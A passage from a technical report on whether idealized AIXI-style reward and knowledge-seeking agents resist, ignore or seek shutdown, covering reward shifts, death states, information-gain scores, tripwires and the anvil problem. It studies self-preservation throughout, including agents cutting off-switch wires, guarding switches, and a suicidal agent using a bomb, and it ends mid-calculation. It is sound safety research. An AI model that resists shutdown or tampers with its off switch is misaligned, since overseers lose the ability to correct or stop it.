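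A constant shift could keep the agent indifferent to shutdown only if its best prospects were the same after every history. Nothing it did or learned could then improve its future rewards, and few people would want to build such an agent. Some later designs replace the constant with a compensation that changes with the agent's prospects. A constant shift is also a problem for operators because the agent resists shutdown most when its prospects are best. A reward agent that has found a delusion box expects the maximum reward of 1 forever, so it will resist shutdown under any shift above −1.

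Exact indifference doesn't guarantee good behavior. According to *On the Computability of AIXI*, when two actions have the same value, the agent can choose between them arbitrarily. That is reasonable if only the agent's value matters, but the choice matters a great deal to an operator, because the tied actions may include leaving the switch alone, pressing it and cutting its wires. If cutting the wires brought even slightly more reward than leaving them alone, the agent would prefer to cut them.

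The crossing point is even less sharp for approximately optimal agents. Testing whether two values are exactly equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal ones, so the paper also considers policies whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the values of staying on and shutting down differ by less than $\varepsilon$, such a policy may do either (own inference), and nobody could predict which from the rewards alone.

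The perilous environment has a further complication. Give the agent there a third action, a button that brings certain shutdown. "Always 1" sinks to 0 at a shift of −1, but the agent does not press the button yet, because "always 2" is still worth $(2-1)/3=\tfrac13$. It presses only below −2. So there are three ranges (own calculation):

- above −½, the agent avoids all risk of death;
- between −½ and −2, it gambles with its life at every step but refuses certain shutdown;
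- below −2, it shuts itself down at once.

If a designer computed the crossing point from the agent's present behavior, which earns 1 per step, they would choose a shift of −1 and get a reckless agent instead of an indifferent one. The calculation has to account for how the shift changes which policy is best.

### Letting death move with the rewards

Shifting the rewards changes the agent's preference about shutdown only if the death reward stays at 0 while the others move. Martin and colleagues point out that a designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state to the environment and setting its reward. If the death reward then shifts by the same amount as the rest, the agent's preferences stay the same. With a shift of −1, the agent that expected 0.6 per step now expects −0.4 if it stays on and −1 if it dies, so staying on is still better by 0.6.

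The construction behind Theorem 5, which turns missing percepts into a death state, sets the death reward to 0. If a designer shifts the rewards before building the death state, the agent's attitude to death changes, because the death reward is still 0 while the other rewards have moved. Shifting all the rewards afterwards moves the death reward too, so the agent's attitude stays the same.

There is a simple way to see what a shift does when death stays at 0. It ranks all policies exactly as if the designer had left the ordinary rewards alone and given death a reward of $-c$ (own derivation). The two values differ only by the constant $c$:

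$$V+cS=\big[V+(-c)(1-S)\big]+c.$$

Subtracting 0.6 from every reward the agent can receive while alive is equivalent to giving it a reward of 0.6 per step after death. Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range controls how strongly the agent is driven to preserve itself. More precisely, the drive depends on the gap between the death reward and the other rewards, and shifting the range changes that gap only because the death reward stays fixed.

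It is stuck only if missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter define the Choquet integral for negative quantities too, and adding a constant to every reward then adds the same constant to the value of every policy, because the worst-case reward moves with the others. Here are the four ways of treating the gap, applied to the perilous environment after a shift of $c$ (own calculation):

| Treatment of the missing probability | "Always 1" | "Always 2" | Can a shift change the preference? |
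|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with a reward fixed at 0 | $1+c$ | $(2+c)/3$ | Yes, at $c=-\tfrac12$ |
| Death state whose reward also shifts | $1+c$ | $\tfrac23+c$ | No |
| Ignorance, with the Choquet integral | $1+c$ | $\tfrac43+c$ | No |
| Rescaled away | $1+c$ | $2+c$ | No |

On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, so no shift in rewards can make it seek the end of its percepts. Only the first row includes a reward agent that seeks death.

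### A tripwire that needs no condition

Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect as a tripwire, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense of a mechanism that shuts an AI system down when it shows some sign of danger. Existing proposals require the designer to specify the signs, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around any specified condition. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would aim to destroy itself from the beginning and would do so as soon as it was competent enough, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence.

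They call the proposal tentative, and Theorem 8 supports only part of it. The theorem describes an agent that knows its environment and can already take a fatal action. The tripwire is meant for an agent that can't yet take one but could become able to. Until then, the agent has a strong reason to look for a way to die. Suppose it expects −0.6 per step, but can instead spend one step at −1 to reach a working off switch. With discount factors of ½, ¼ and so on, continuing is worth −0.6 and searching is worth −0.5, so the agent prefers to search (own calculation). Its operators could not deter it with a lower reward if −1 were already the lowest in the range.

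Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should be read as death, and that matters here too. An AIXI with negative rewards prefers actions after which its mixture predicts no more percepts. It might therefore seek events after which its models can make no predictions, yet still be running afterwards.

Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), who developed the tripwire idea into a broader proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, mention negative rewards as a possible remedy for one flaw in simpler training. An AI system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value the pressing, and disconnect the button so that it can press it again. Negative rewards would make shutdown itself the goal. But Goldstein and Robinson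 also warn that a system with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population, and that one that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none survived.

Lemma 6 shows why negative rewards alone would not prevent this. Any action that is certain to kill the agent before its next percept has value 0, whether it uses a switch or a bomb. If the bomb is within reach and the switch is a few steps away, the agent uses the bomb.

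## Does a knowledge-seeking agent avoid shutdown under every definition?

Whether a knowledge-seeking agent avoids shutdown depends on how it scores information and how it models death. It has no reward signal that a designer could shift, but its score still has a zero, and a percept that never arrives must have some value relative to that zero. An agent that scores information gain as a divergence avoids guaranteed shutdown as long as it has something left to learn. An entropy-seeker also avoids guaranteed shutdown, but it is attracted to the risk of shutdown. Under the original form of the square score, shutdown scores higher than anything the agent could learn. Normalization hides the danger of shutdown from all of these agents.

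### Information gain when the percepts stop

The premise that information gain is never negative needs a new proof here, because Gibbs' inequality doesn't cover semimeasures. If one writes the expected gain as the average divergence of each candidate's prediction from the mixture's, a candidate's divergence can be negative. Suppose two candidates have weight ½ each, and an action returns the same percept under both, but the agent survives it with probability 0.1 under the first and 1 under the second. The mixture gives the percept probability 0.55, so the first candidate's divergence is $0.1\log_2(0.1/0.55)\approx-0.25$ bits. The average over both candidates is still positive, at 0.31 bits, but Gibbs' inequality can't be used to prove that (own calculation).

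It helps to look at the agent's beliefs instead of its predictions (own proof). Measure loss lowers the probability that a percept arrives. If one does arrive, Bayes' rule divides by exactly the probability that the mixture gave it, so the new weights sum to 1:

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu|e)=\sum_\nu\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}=\frac{\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}=1.$$

The logarithm satisfies $\ln x\le x-1$ for every positive $x$. Setting $x=w_\nu/w(\nu|e)$ for each candidate that still has weight gives

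$$-u(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu|e)\log_2\frac{w_\nu}{w(\nu|e)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\ln2}\Big(\sum_\nu w_\nu-1\Big)\;\le\;0.$$

So $u(e)\ge0$ for every percept, however much probability is missing from the predictions. The proof also holds when the old weights sum to less than 1, as AIXI's do at the start.

If no percept arrives, the agent makes no update and gains no information. The expected gain from an action's next percept is therefore $\sum_e\xi(e)\,u(e)$, where no term is negative, and later steps add more non-negative terms. If an action is certain to end the percepts, every $\xi(e)$ is 0, so the total is 0. Martin and colleagues needed only these two facts to prove Theorem 7, which says that a reward agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain immediate death. By the same reasoning, the fatal action cannot be the best one for a knowledge-seeking agent if any other action has a positive expected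 gain, now or later. Theorem 8, about agents that seek death, has no counterpart here because information gain is never negative.

Theorem 7 doesn't apply unchanged to information-seekers, however. It is about AIμ, which knows its environment. An information-seeker that knew its environment would expect to gain no information from any action, so every action would be worth 0 and the agent would have no preference about its off switch. Martin and colleagues leave out this case. The version for information-seekers needs an agent that is sure one action is fatal but unsure about something else. Every candidate with positive weight must give the fatal action a measure loss of 1, and at least two of them must disagree about something the agent could observe by acting differently.

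Ring and Orseau avoid this difficulty with a hybrid. Their "optimal" knowledge-seeker plans using the true environment but scores itself using the beliefs of an agent that doesn't know that environment. If the hybrid used information gain, the result would hold for it too, because the proof covers each percept separately and doesn't depend on which agent assigns the probabilities.

Aslanides and colleagues define information gain as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. With measure loss, this drop and the divergence are no longer equal on average (own calculation), so the choice between them now matters. Suppose the agent gives environment A a weight of 0.9 and environment B a weight of 0.1. An action returns the same percept in both, but the agent survives it with probability 1/9 in A and always survives it in B. The percept then has probability 0.2 under the mixture. If the agent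 receives it, the weights move to 50:50 and the entropy of its beliefs rises by 0.53 bits. The expected drop is therefore $0.2\cdot(-0.53)\approx-0.11$ bits. Certain shutdown gives 0, so an agent that maximizes the entropy drop and has one step left would prefer shutdown to this action.

The average is negative because it leaves out the case where the agent dies. Death would have been evidence for A and would have lowered the entropy, but no agent is left to make the update. The divergence for the same action is 0.74 bits if the percept arrives and 0.15 on average, so by that measure the action still scores higher than shutdown. If death is defined as a missing percept, only the divergence supports the argument for resistance.

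Wyeth and Hutter's framework also leaves open whether knowledge gained before the agent dies counts. It counts if the score adds up the gains at each step, but if the score includes only histories that reach a fixed later step, an agent that dies before then gets nothing. Ring and Orseau's agent uses the second kind of score, since it counts only its utility $m$ steps ahead.

Suppose one experiment yields 1 bit and then destroys the agent, while another yields 0.2 bits and leaves it running with nothing more to learn. An agent that adds up its gains chooses the destructive experiment, because 1 bit is more than 0.2. An agent whose gains count only if it reaches the later step chooses the safe one, because it would get 0.2 bits instead of 0 (own calculation). Both would refuse an immediate shutdown, but only the second protects what it already knows.

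### When death is itself a percept

Under Theorem 5, a missing percept and a death state are equivalent for a reward agent because the death percept has a reward of 0. But an information-seeking agent updates its beliefs on the death percept as it does on any other, so the first death percept can give it information.

Take an off switch that either works or is broken, at even odds, and an agent that considers pressing it (own calculation). If the switch is broken, an ordinary percept arrives. The weight of "broken" then rises from ½ to 1, for a gain of $\log_2 2=1$ bit. What happens if the switch works depends on the model:

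- With a missing percept, the agent learns nothing. Pressing is worth $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=0.5$ bits.
- With a death state, the death percept arrives and the weight of "works" rises to 1, again for a gain of 1 bit. Pressing is worth $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot1=1$ bit.

The same policy has different values under the two definitions of death, so Theorem 5 fails for information-seekers. The difference can also change what the agent does. For example, suppose the agent has a meter that tests whether the switch is connected and is right 90% of the time. If the switch is equally likely to be connected or disconnected, one reading gives 0.53 bits of information on average. An agent that plans only one step ahead will use the meter if death is defined as a missing percept, but will press the switch if death is defined as a death state.

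In general, a death state adds to the value of an action's next percept the amount

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu L_\nu\log_2\frac{L_\nu}{L_\xi},$$

where $L_\nu$ is the chance of death according to candidate $\nu$ and $L_\xi$ is the mixture's average (own derivation). The amount is 0 if all candidates agree on the risk, whether it is one in a hundred or certainty, and positive if they don't. So a death that the agent fully expects is worth nothing in either model. A doubtful death pays a fee on entry.

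The agent learns from the death percept only the first time, because all remaining candidates then predict the same percept forever. Orseau and colleagues show that their information-seeking agent "avoids taking actions leading to inescapable traps", and a death state is such a trap. The one-time gain in information doesn't contradict their result as long as the agent expects to learn more by staying out of the trap than by entering it. But in a class as large as AIXI's, some candidates will predict that the supposed death percept stops repeating after, for example, a million steps. An agent that gives those candidates some weight still expects to learn a little by waiting, so even a death state it has already entered is worth slightly more than 0 (own inference).

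For a real off switch, 0.5 bits is the better figure, because a machine that has been switched off receives no more percepts and so doesn't find out that the switch worked. A modeler who adds a death percept just to avoid semimeasures therefore gives the agent a reason to press the switch that a real machine wouldn't have. The modeler can fix this by scoring the death percept as 0, however much it changes the agent's beliefs. All the terms that contain it then vanish, as they do in the proof of Theorem 5, and the two models agree again (own observation).

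### An agent that cannot expect to die

Leike and Hutter constructed a small example to show why knowledge-seekers might need normalization. The agent assigns weight ½ to each of two environments and can take action $\alpha$ or $\beta$. With probability 0.1, action $\alpha$ returns a percept that is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so the agent learns which environment it is in. With probability 0.5, action $\beta$ returns a percept that is 0 in both environments, so the agent learns nothing from it. If either action returns no percept, the environment ends.

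An entropy-seeker with an unnormalized mixture assigns a probability of 0.05 to each of the two percepts that can follow action $\alpha$, so it values $\alpha$ at $-2\cdot0.05\log_2 0.05\approx0.432$. It values action $\beta$ at $-0.5\log_2 0.5=0.5$, and therefore prefers $\beta$, even though it can learn nothing from it. According to Leike and Hutter, the agent mistakes the probability missing from its predictions for knowledge.

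The mistake also makes the agent reckless. An action that returns a single predictable percept, and that the agent survives with probability $s$, has an entropy score of $-s\log_2 s$. The score is 0 if the action is safe and peaks at 0.53 bits when $s=1/e$, where the agent dies 63% of the time (own calculation). An unnormalized entropy-seeker therefore prefers a likely death to a safe but predictable step. It avoids certain shutdown, which scores 0, but accepts a high risk of shutdown. Adding a death state makes this worse, because the death percept also contributes to the entropy. A 50% chance of death then scores 1 bit, the same as an experiment with two equally likely outcomes.

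After normalization, each percept of $\alpha$ has a probability of ½ and the percept of $\beta$ has a probability of 1, so $\alpha$ scores 1 bit and $\beta$ scores 0. Information gain ranks $\alpha$ above $\beta$ even with an unnormalized mixture, since $\alpha$ is worth $0.1\cdot1=0.1$ bits and $\beta$ is worth 0. Only the first row below comes from Leike and Hutter. The other rows are this report's own calculations.

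| Score | Action $\alpha$ | Action $\beta$ | Certain shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, missing percept | 0.432 | 0.5 | 0 | $\beta$ |
| Entropy, death state | 0.569 | 1 | 0 | $\beta$ |
| Entropy, normalized mixture | 1 | 0 | Undefined | $\alpha$ |
| Information gain, missing percept or death state | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | $\alpha$ |

The last two agents both choose $\alpha$. The information-seeker accepts a 90% chance of death because it has only one step and no action it values more. The normalized entropy-seeker gives the chance of death no weight. The difference affects their choices if we add a third action that distinguishes the two environments just as $\alpha$ does but always returns a percept (own calculation). The information-seeker values this safe test at 1 bit and $\alpha$ at 0.1 bits, so it takes the safe test. The normalized agent values both at 1 bit, so it has no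 preference between them, and it would choose $\alpha$ if $\alpha$ were even slightly more informative.

In the example of the doubtful off switch, the mixture gives the ordinary percept a probability of ½, from the candidate in which the switch is broken, and assigns the other ½ to no percept. Normalization raises the ½ to 1, so the agent predicts with certainty that pressing the switch will leave it running, although its weights still give a probability of ½ that the switch works. If it goes on updating those weights by Bayes' rule, it is also certain that it will learn the switch is broken (own calculation). Such an agent would neither guard the switch nor stay away from it, because it predicts that the switch has no effect.

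Leike and Hutter recommend normalization for other reasons. The normalized predictor predicts at least as well as the unnormalized one, and a computer can still approximate it in the limit. These are good reasons to normalize when the missing probability is an artifact of programs that stop, but not if some of it represents a real danger.

### A formula that is only half normalized

Leike and Hutter's own definition of the information-seeking value has a quirk that matters for shutdown. For a single step from the beginning, the printed formula comes to

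$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi_{\text{norm}}(e)}.$$

The mixture in the denominator is normalized, but the candidates are not. If $S$ is the mixture's probability that a percept arrives, then $\xi_{\text{norm}}(e)=\xi(e)/S$, and the formula splits into two parts (own derivation):

$$\text{information gain}\;+\;S\log_2 S.$$

The second part is 0 if the agent is certain to survive. It is also 0 if the agent is certain to die, provided that impossible percepts count for nothing. For any survival probability between 0 and 1, it is negative. An uninformative action that the agent survives with probability $s$ scores $s\log_2 s$, which is −0.5 for action $\beta$. Action $\alpha$ scores $0.1-0.332=-0.232$, so the agent still prefers $\alpha$ to $\beta$, as it should. But if the agent also had an off switch that was certain to work, the formula, read literally, would have it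 press the switch, because certain death scores 0 and both of these risky actions score less.

This is most likely a slip of notation. Leike restated the definition in a thesis a year later, using the plain mixture $\xi$ in both places and assuming for that section that $\xi$ is a measure. Under that assumption, $S=1$, so the second part disappears and the two formulas agree. The difference doesn't affect the earlier paper's results, which concern how well a computer could approximate the agent, because the proof works for both versions.

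However, the thesis assumes a mixture without any measure loss, which can't contain a candidate environment that might stop producing percepts. Under that assumption, an information-seeker's death can be represented only as a death state (own inference). AIXI's class doesn't satisfy the assumption. Dropping it but keeping the thesis's formula gives the score for which the proof above shows that gains are never negative. That score is the sensible definition for an agent whose percepts can end.

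### The square score and its zero

Ring and Orseau's original utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the prior weight of the environments not yet ruled out. Everitt and colleagues use $1-\rho(h)$, which they describe in a footnote as a slight deviation. Adding 1 to each utility is harmless only if all futures contain the same number of utilities, which is not the case when shutdown is modeled as a missing percept.

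Two deterministic environments with weight ½ each are enough to show the effect. A test rules out one of them, while idling rules out neither. The table gives the utility after one step (own calculation).

| Action | $-\rho(h)$ | $1-\rho(h)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Test | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Idle | −1 | 0 |
| Certain shutdown, missing percept | 0 | 0 |
| Certain shutdown, death state | −1 | 0 |

With the original utility and a missing percept, shutdown beats the test, and the test beats idling. Learning doesn't solve the problem. As long as the true environment is in the class, $\rho(h)$ stays above 0, so a living agent's utility is always negative and Theorem 8's reasoning applies. Suppose the agent halves $\rho(h)$ at every step, which is very fast learning, and adds up its utilities with discount factors of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Its total is

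$$-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18-\dots=-\tfrac13,$$

compared with −1 for idling forever and 0 for immediate shutdown (own calculation). Adding 1 to every utility changes these totals to ⅔, 0 and 0, and now the agent stays on to learn. The "slight deviation" separates an agent that seeks shutdown from one that avoids it.

The difference doesn't show up in either paper. Everitt and colleagues model beliefs as probability distributions that give every percept a positive probability, so percepts never stop. I infer that a death state can't be certain in their model either, since some other percept always remains possible. In Ring and Orseau's model, a rewritten agent still receives percepts, so their conclusion that the knowledge-seeker tries to survive is reasonable there. That conclusion would be backwards if applied to shutdown with the utility as they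 wrote it.

With a death state, the sign doesn't matter, because the death percept is scored like any other. If the agent was sure that percept would come, receiving it rules out no environment, so shutdown is as bad as idling in both columns. Wyeth and Hutter's framework also allows the same result without a death state, by giving a finished history the utility it had at its last step. The agent then keeps its score at death, so shutdown by itself is neither a reward nor a punishment.

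The utility $1-\rho(h)$ rewards the agent at each step for everything it has learned so far, while information gain rewards only what is new. Suppose the agent has run the test and has nothing more to learn. An agent that maximizes information gain now expects a gain of 0 whether it stays on or not, so it is indifferent to shutdown. An agent with utility $1-\rho(h)$ still receives 0.5 at every step for knowing which environment is true, and it will resist shutdown because it loses that utility if its percepts stop. With a death state, it would continue to receive the 0.5 after death and would be indifferent too (own calculation).

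Adding 1 doesn't remove the attraction to risk either. At the start, when $\rho(h)=1$, an uninformative action that the agent survives with probability $s$ is worth $s(1-s)$, so a fifty-fifty chance of death is worth ¼ and safe idling is worth 0. As with entropy, this is because surviving counts as evidence against the candidates in which the agent would have died, or simply as an improbable event. With missing percepts, the attraction disappears once the agent has learned enough to bring $\rho(h)$ down to ½, because it then has more to lose by dying than it could gain by surviving a risk (own calculation).

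In the table, "certain shutdown" means that shutdown is certain under every candidate while the agent still has something to learn. "Risk" means an action that has the same chance of death under every candidate and otherwise returns one predictable percept. The last column applies to missing percepts that normalization has removed, but a normalized agent can still enter a death state.

| Score | Missing percept | Death state | Normalized |
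|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, as divergence | Avoids certain shutdown; risk has no appeal | Avoids certain shutdown; doubtful shutdown pays a one-time gain | Cannot see the risk |
| Information gain, as drop in entropy | Can prefer certain shutdown to an action it might survive | Same as divergence on average | Cannot see the risk |
| Shannon entropy | Avoids certain shutdown; prefers risk to safe idling | Avoids certain shutdown; risk is more attractive still | Cannot see the risk |
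| Square, $-\rho(h)$ | Seeks certain shutdown | Avoids certain shutdown; prefers risk to safe idling | Cannot see the risk |
| Square, $1-\rho(h)$ | Avoids certain shutdown; prefers some risk to idling while it knows little | Avoids certain shutdown; prefers risk to safe idling | Cannot see the risk |

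## Can it learn that shutdown is possible, and would it test its own off switch?

An agent resists shutdown only if it believes that shutdown can happen. In the examples so far, the agent had this belief from the start, as a weight on some environment in which its percepts may stop. A learning agent revises its weights as it observes more, but it never observes its own shutdown.

### Survival as evidence of safety

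Martin and colleagues proved three theorems about what a Bayesian agent comes to believe about its risk of dying. All three assume that the true environment $\mu$ is among the agent's candidates.

Theorem 9 covers safe environments, which have no measure loss. If $\mu$ is computable and safe, the mixture's measure loss goes to 0 with probability 1, whatever the agent does. This happens because the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, which sum to 1.

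Theorem 10 covers risky environments. It compares $\mu$ with its normalized version $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, in which the agent cannot die, and assumes that both are in the class. When a percept $e$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of their weights by

$$\frac{\mu(e)}{\mu_{\text{norm}}(e)}=1-L_\mu,$$

which is the probability of surviving the step according to $\mu$. This factor is never above 1, so the ratio $w_\mu/w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}$ never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a real risk. Only the agent's death would count in favor of $\mu$, and then no agent is left to do the update.

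Suppose an agent considers two environments that differ only in their danger. In R it dies with probability 0.1 at every step, and in S it never dies. It starts with a weight of 0.9 on R (own calculation).

| Steps survived | Weight of R | Estimated risk at the next step | Chance of surviving this long in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.52 | 5.2% | 12% |
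| 50 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

If R is the true environment, the risk is 10% in every row. If the risk were higher, a surviving agent would become confident that it is safe even faster. At a risk of 50% per step, the weight of R would fall to 0.01 after ten steps.

Martin and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since the agent sees only histories in which it is alive. But a survivor that gives R a weight of 0.04 has the odds right. If 900 of 1,000 such agents were in R and 100 in S, about 5 of the 900 would still be running after fifty steps, along with all 100 in S. The 5 survivors in R are badly wrong about their own situation, and they can't observe anything that would correct them.

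Theorem 11 extends the result to AIXI's whole mixture. Even if $\mu$ is risky, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to 0 along the actions it takes. In the proof, the expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's predictions and those of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ is at most $\ln 2\cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$. This is finite, so the differences must go to 0. The bound depends on AIXI's starting weights, so the theorem doesn't hold for every Bayesian agent. It also concerns the limit of infinitely many steps, which no agent in R would live to reach (own observation), so the table is more useful for an environment like R.

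These theorems concern beliefs, not goals, and hold for any sequence of actions, so they apply equally to a knowledge-seeking agent that uses AIXI's mixture (own inference). If its operators might switch it off at random at any step, then the longer the agent runs, the less it will expect shutdown and the less reason it will have to guard the switch.

### The cliff

The agent becomes confident only about the safety of the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. Action $a$ is always safe and returns the same percept each time. Action $a'$ is a jump off the cliff, which kills the agent before any percept arrives. If the agent always takes $a$, then $\mu$ and a version of $\mu$ in which jumping is harmless predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The agent becomes certain that it will go on living, but still believes that it could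 die if it jumped.

According to Martin and colleagues, AIXI will never jump. An agent that knows $\mu$ certainly won't, but AIXI must first believe that jumping is dangerous. Suppose walking on brings a reward of 0.6 per step, and jumping brings either death or 0.8 per step forever. The jump is then worth 0.8 times the probability the agent assigns to its being harmless, so the agent will jump if that probability exceeds ¾ (own calculation). An agent that starts with even odds values the jump at 0.4, so it never jumps and its odds never change.

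The starting weights therefore matter much more here than in pure prediction, where, as Aslanides notes, enough data can overcome any bias in a universal prior. An acting agent chooses which data it gets. Leike and Hutter describe the same limit for AIXI in general, which learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but usually not of those it doesn't take.

Many off switches are more like the cliff than like R. If operators would shut an agent down only for a particular misbehavior, an agent that never misbehaves gets no evidence about whether they would actually do it, so its initial belief in the threat doesn't change.

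### Agents drawn to untried actions

A reward agent can leave the cliff unexplored because not knowing what would happen there doesn't reduce its reward. For an information-seeking agent, an untried action is a source of information if its candidate hypotheses disagree about the outcome, and the longer the agent runs, the fewer such sources remain. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. That result would fail if the agent stayed unsure forever about what its off switch does. So, where death is modeled as a percept, the agent must eventually either press the switch or learn its effect in some other way (own inference).

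In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that determined exploration can end very badly. Their theorems are about reward agents that are asymptotically optimal. In the strong form of asymptotic optimality, the agent's expected reward in every computable environment eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best still achievable from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard because it can't achieve anything better there.

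The main step is a "Try Everything" lemma. An agent with the strong guarantee repeats every computable course of action infinitely often, from every recognizable situation that keeps coming up. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action. Some computable environment behaves just like the true one until the next try, and then gives the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out, and the guarantee covers it too, so the agent has to try again, however many times it has already tried.

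If one of those courses destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to 0. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, fewer than 1 agent in 100 survives 500 tries (own calculation). The agent can escape destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". The agent therefore ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever. A second theorem gives a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

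Two of the agents to which this applies, BayesExp and Inq, take their exploration methods from knowledge-seekers. BayesExp follows an information-seeking policy whenever the expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, and Inq explores with a probability that depends on the expected gain. AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth at most 0.455. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to give up at that point.

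The theorems don't settle what a pure knowledge-seeker would do. It doesn't have to meet any guarantee about reward, and it can learn only once from a switch that either works or doesn't. It also loses all later discoveries if it dies, whereas BayesExp, once it has begun a burst of exploration, plans only to the end of that burst. The knowledge-seeker also doesn't value the perfect foresight that comes with being trapped. Orseau points out in the MIRI interview that an agent whose goal was to predict every possible future might jump into a trap where all its observations are the same, because it could then predict them perfectly.

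### The anvil problem

All of this assumes that the agent can represent its own destruction. An old objection to AIXI is that it cannot. Fox's wiki entry *Anvil Problem* traces the objection to a March 2008 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", because it cannot conceive of any outside event changing the structure of its own computation. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will go on choosing the best action at every future step. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who can hold the whole game in mind and never has to think about their own brain.

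The objection matters more for a knowledge-seeker than for AIXI, because a knowledge-seeker's only motive is to see what happens. Part of the objection is correct: AIXI cannot represent a change in how it computes its decisions. Its class contains only environments that a program can compute, and no program can compute AIXI, so no environment in the class contains AIXI. But the objection's other claim, that AIXI cannot predict the end of its percepts, is wrong. The class includes programs that stop and programs that send the same blank percept forever after the anvil lands.

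This was Orseau's point about the falling anvil, and it holds as long as the robot's sensors and effectors belong to the environment. Orseau adds that this reply requires a "brain" that is unbreakable, doesn't age and is immune to drugs, heat and magnetic fields. Without those assumptions, the agent may compute its actions differently from the way it assumes it will, and Orseau thinks tampering is even easier with source code than with a human brain. An off switch acts on the brain, but a complete and permanent shutdown affects the percepts in the same way as losing every sensor, so the reply still applies (own inference). It does not apply when an operator rewrites the agent and leaves it running.

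An agent that can represent death may still not expect it. Commenters on Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) discussed whether AIXI could learn about death by watching it happen to others. One objected that the destruction of an identical twin is just another percept to the survivor, whose own percepts continue. Another proposed letting several machines read each other's percepts. If an anvil fell on one, the others would see its percepts turn to garbage and might conclude that they should avoid anvils. A third imagined one agent spread over linked machines in different places, which could learn that it loses its view of a place whenever the machine there is destroyed.

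Evidence of this kind helps, but Theorem 10 still applies. The evidence raises the weight of environments in which anvils destroy machines, relative to those in which they don't. It cannot favor such an environment over its normalized version, in which anvils destroy every machine except the agent's own, because both predict the twin's fate equally well (own inference). The choice between those two depends only on their starting weights.

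Fox mentions an argument that a different remedy, changing how AIXI treats its own past actions, may be enough in practice. The modified agent works out which actions it should have taken and compares them with what it sees its body doing. If engineers tamper with its hardware without destroying it, the two stop matching, and the agent learns that certain physical events corrupt its actions. It could then infer that dropping an anvil on the hardware would corrupt them permanently, even without believing that the hardware computes its choices.

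Researchers have also tried to model the agent as part of its world from the beginning. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to do this, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as free choices and predicts only percepts. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's predictor to a single sequence of actions and percepts, so that the same rules might explain both.

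Joint AIXI can provably fail to learn even an environment that only copies each action back as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the percepts it receives goes to 0 as the sequence grows, while ordinary AIXI's probability stays above a fixed positive number. The proof uses the same sequences of repeated bits that Lattimore and colleagues used to show that Solomonoff's predictor can fail. If joint AIXI normalizes its predictor, it does learn every deterministic environment, meaning that its probability for the correct next percept goes to 1.

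The paper doesn't discuss death, but if measure loss is read as a chance of death, its two results together imply that joint AIXI keeps expecting to die in a perfectly safe environment (own inference). Normalization divides the probability of the correct percept by $1-L$, where $L$ is the measure loss. On the troublesome sequences the normalized probability goes to 1 while the unnormalized one does not, so $L$ cannot go to 0. Theorem 9 fails for joint AIXI. Normalization removes the false expectation of death, but it also hides real dangers.

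These are worst cases, in which an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence itself. They think more highly of another design, reflective AIXI. It uses a special kind of oracle to bring the agent and its environments to the same level of computability, so the agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself.

### When to press a switch that may be fatal

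Suppose an information-seeking agent does take the danger seriously. It has an off switch that works with probability ½, and four harmless experiments worth $g$ bits each. Pressing the switch is worth 1 bit, assuming the agent receives death as an informative percept. All figures from here on are this report's own calculations.

Without discounting, the agent presses the switch last and collects $4g+1$ bits in total. If it pressed the switch first, it would have only an even chance of reaching the other experiments, so it would expect $1+2g$ bits.

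Discounting gives it a reason to hurry. With a discount factor of 0.5, the five steps have weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1⁄16, and the totals are

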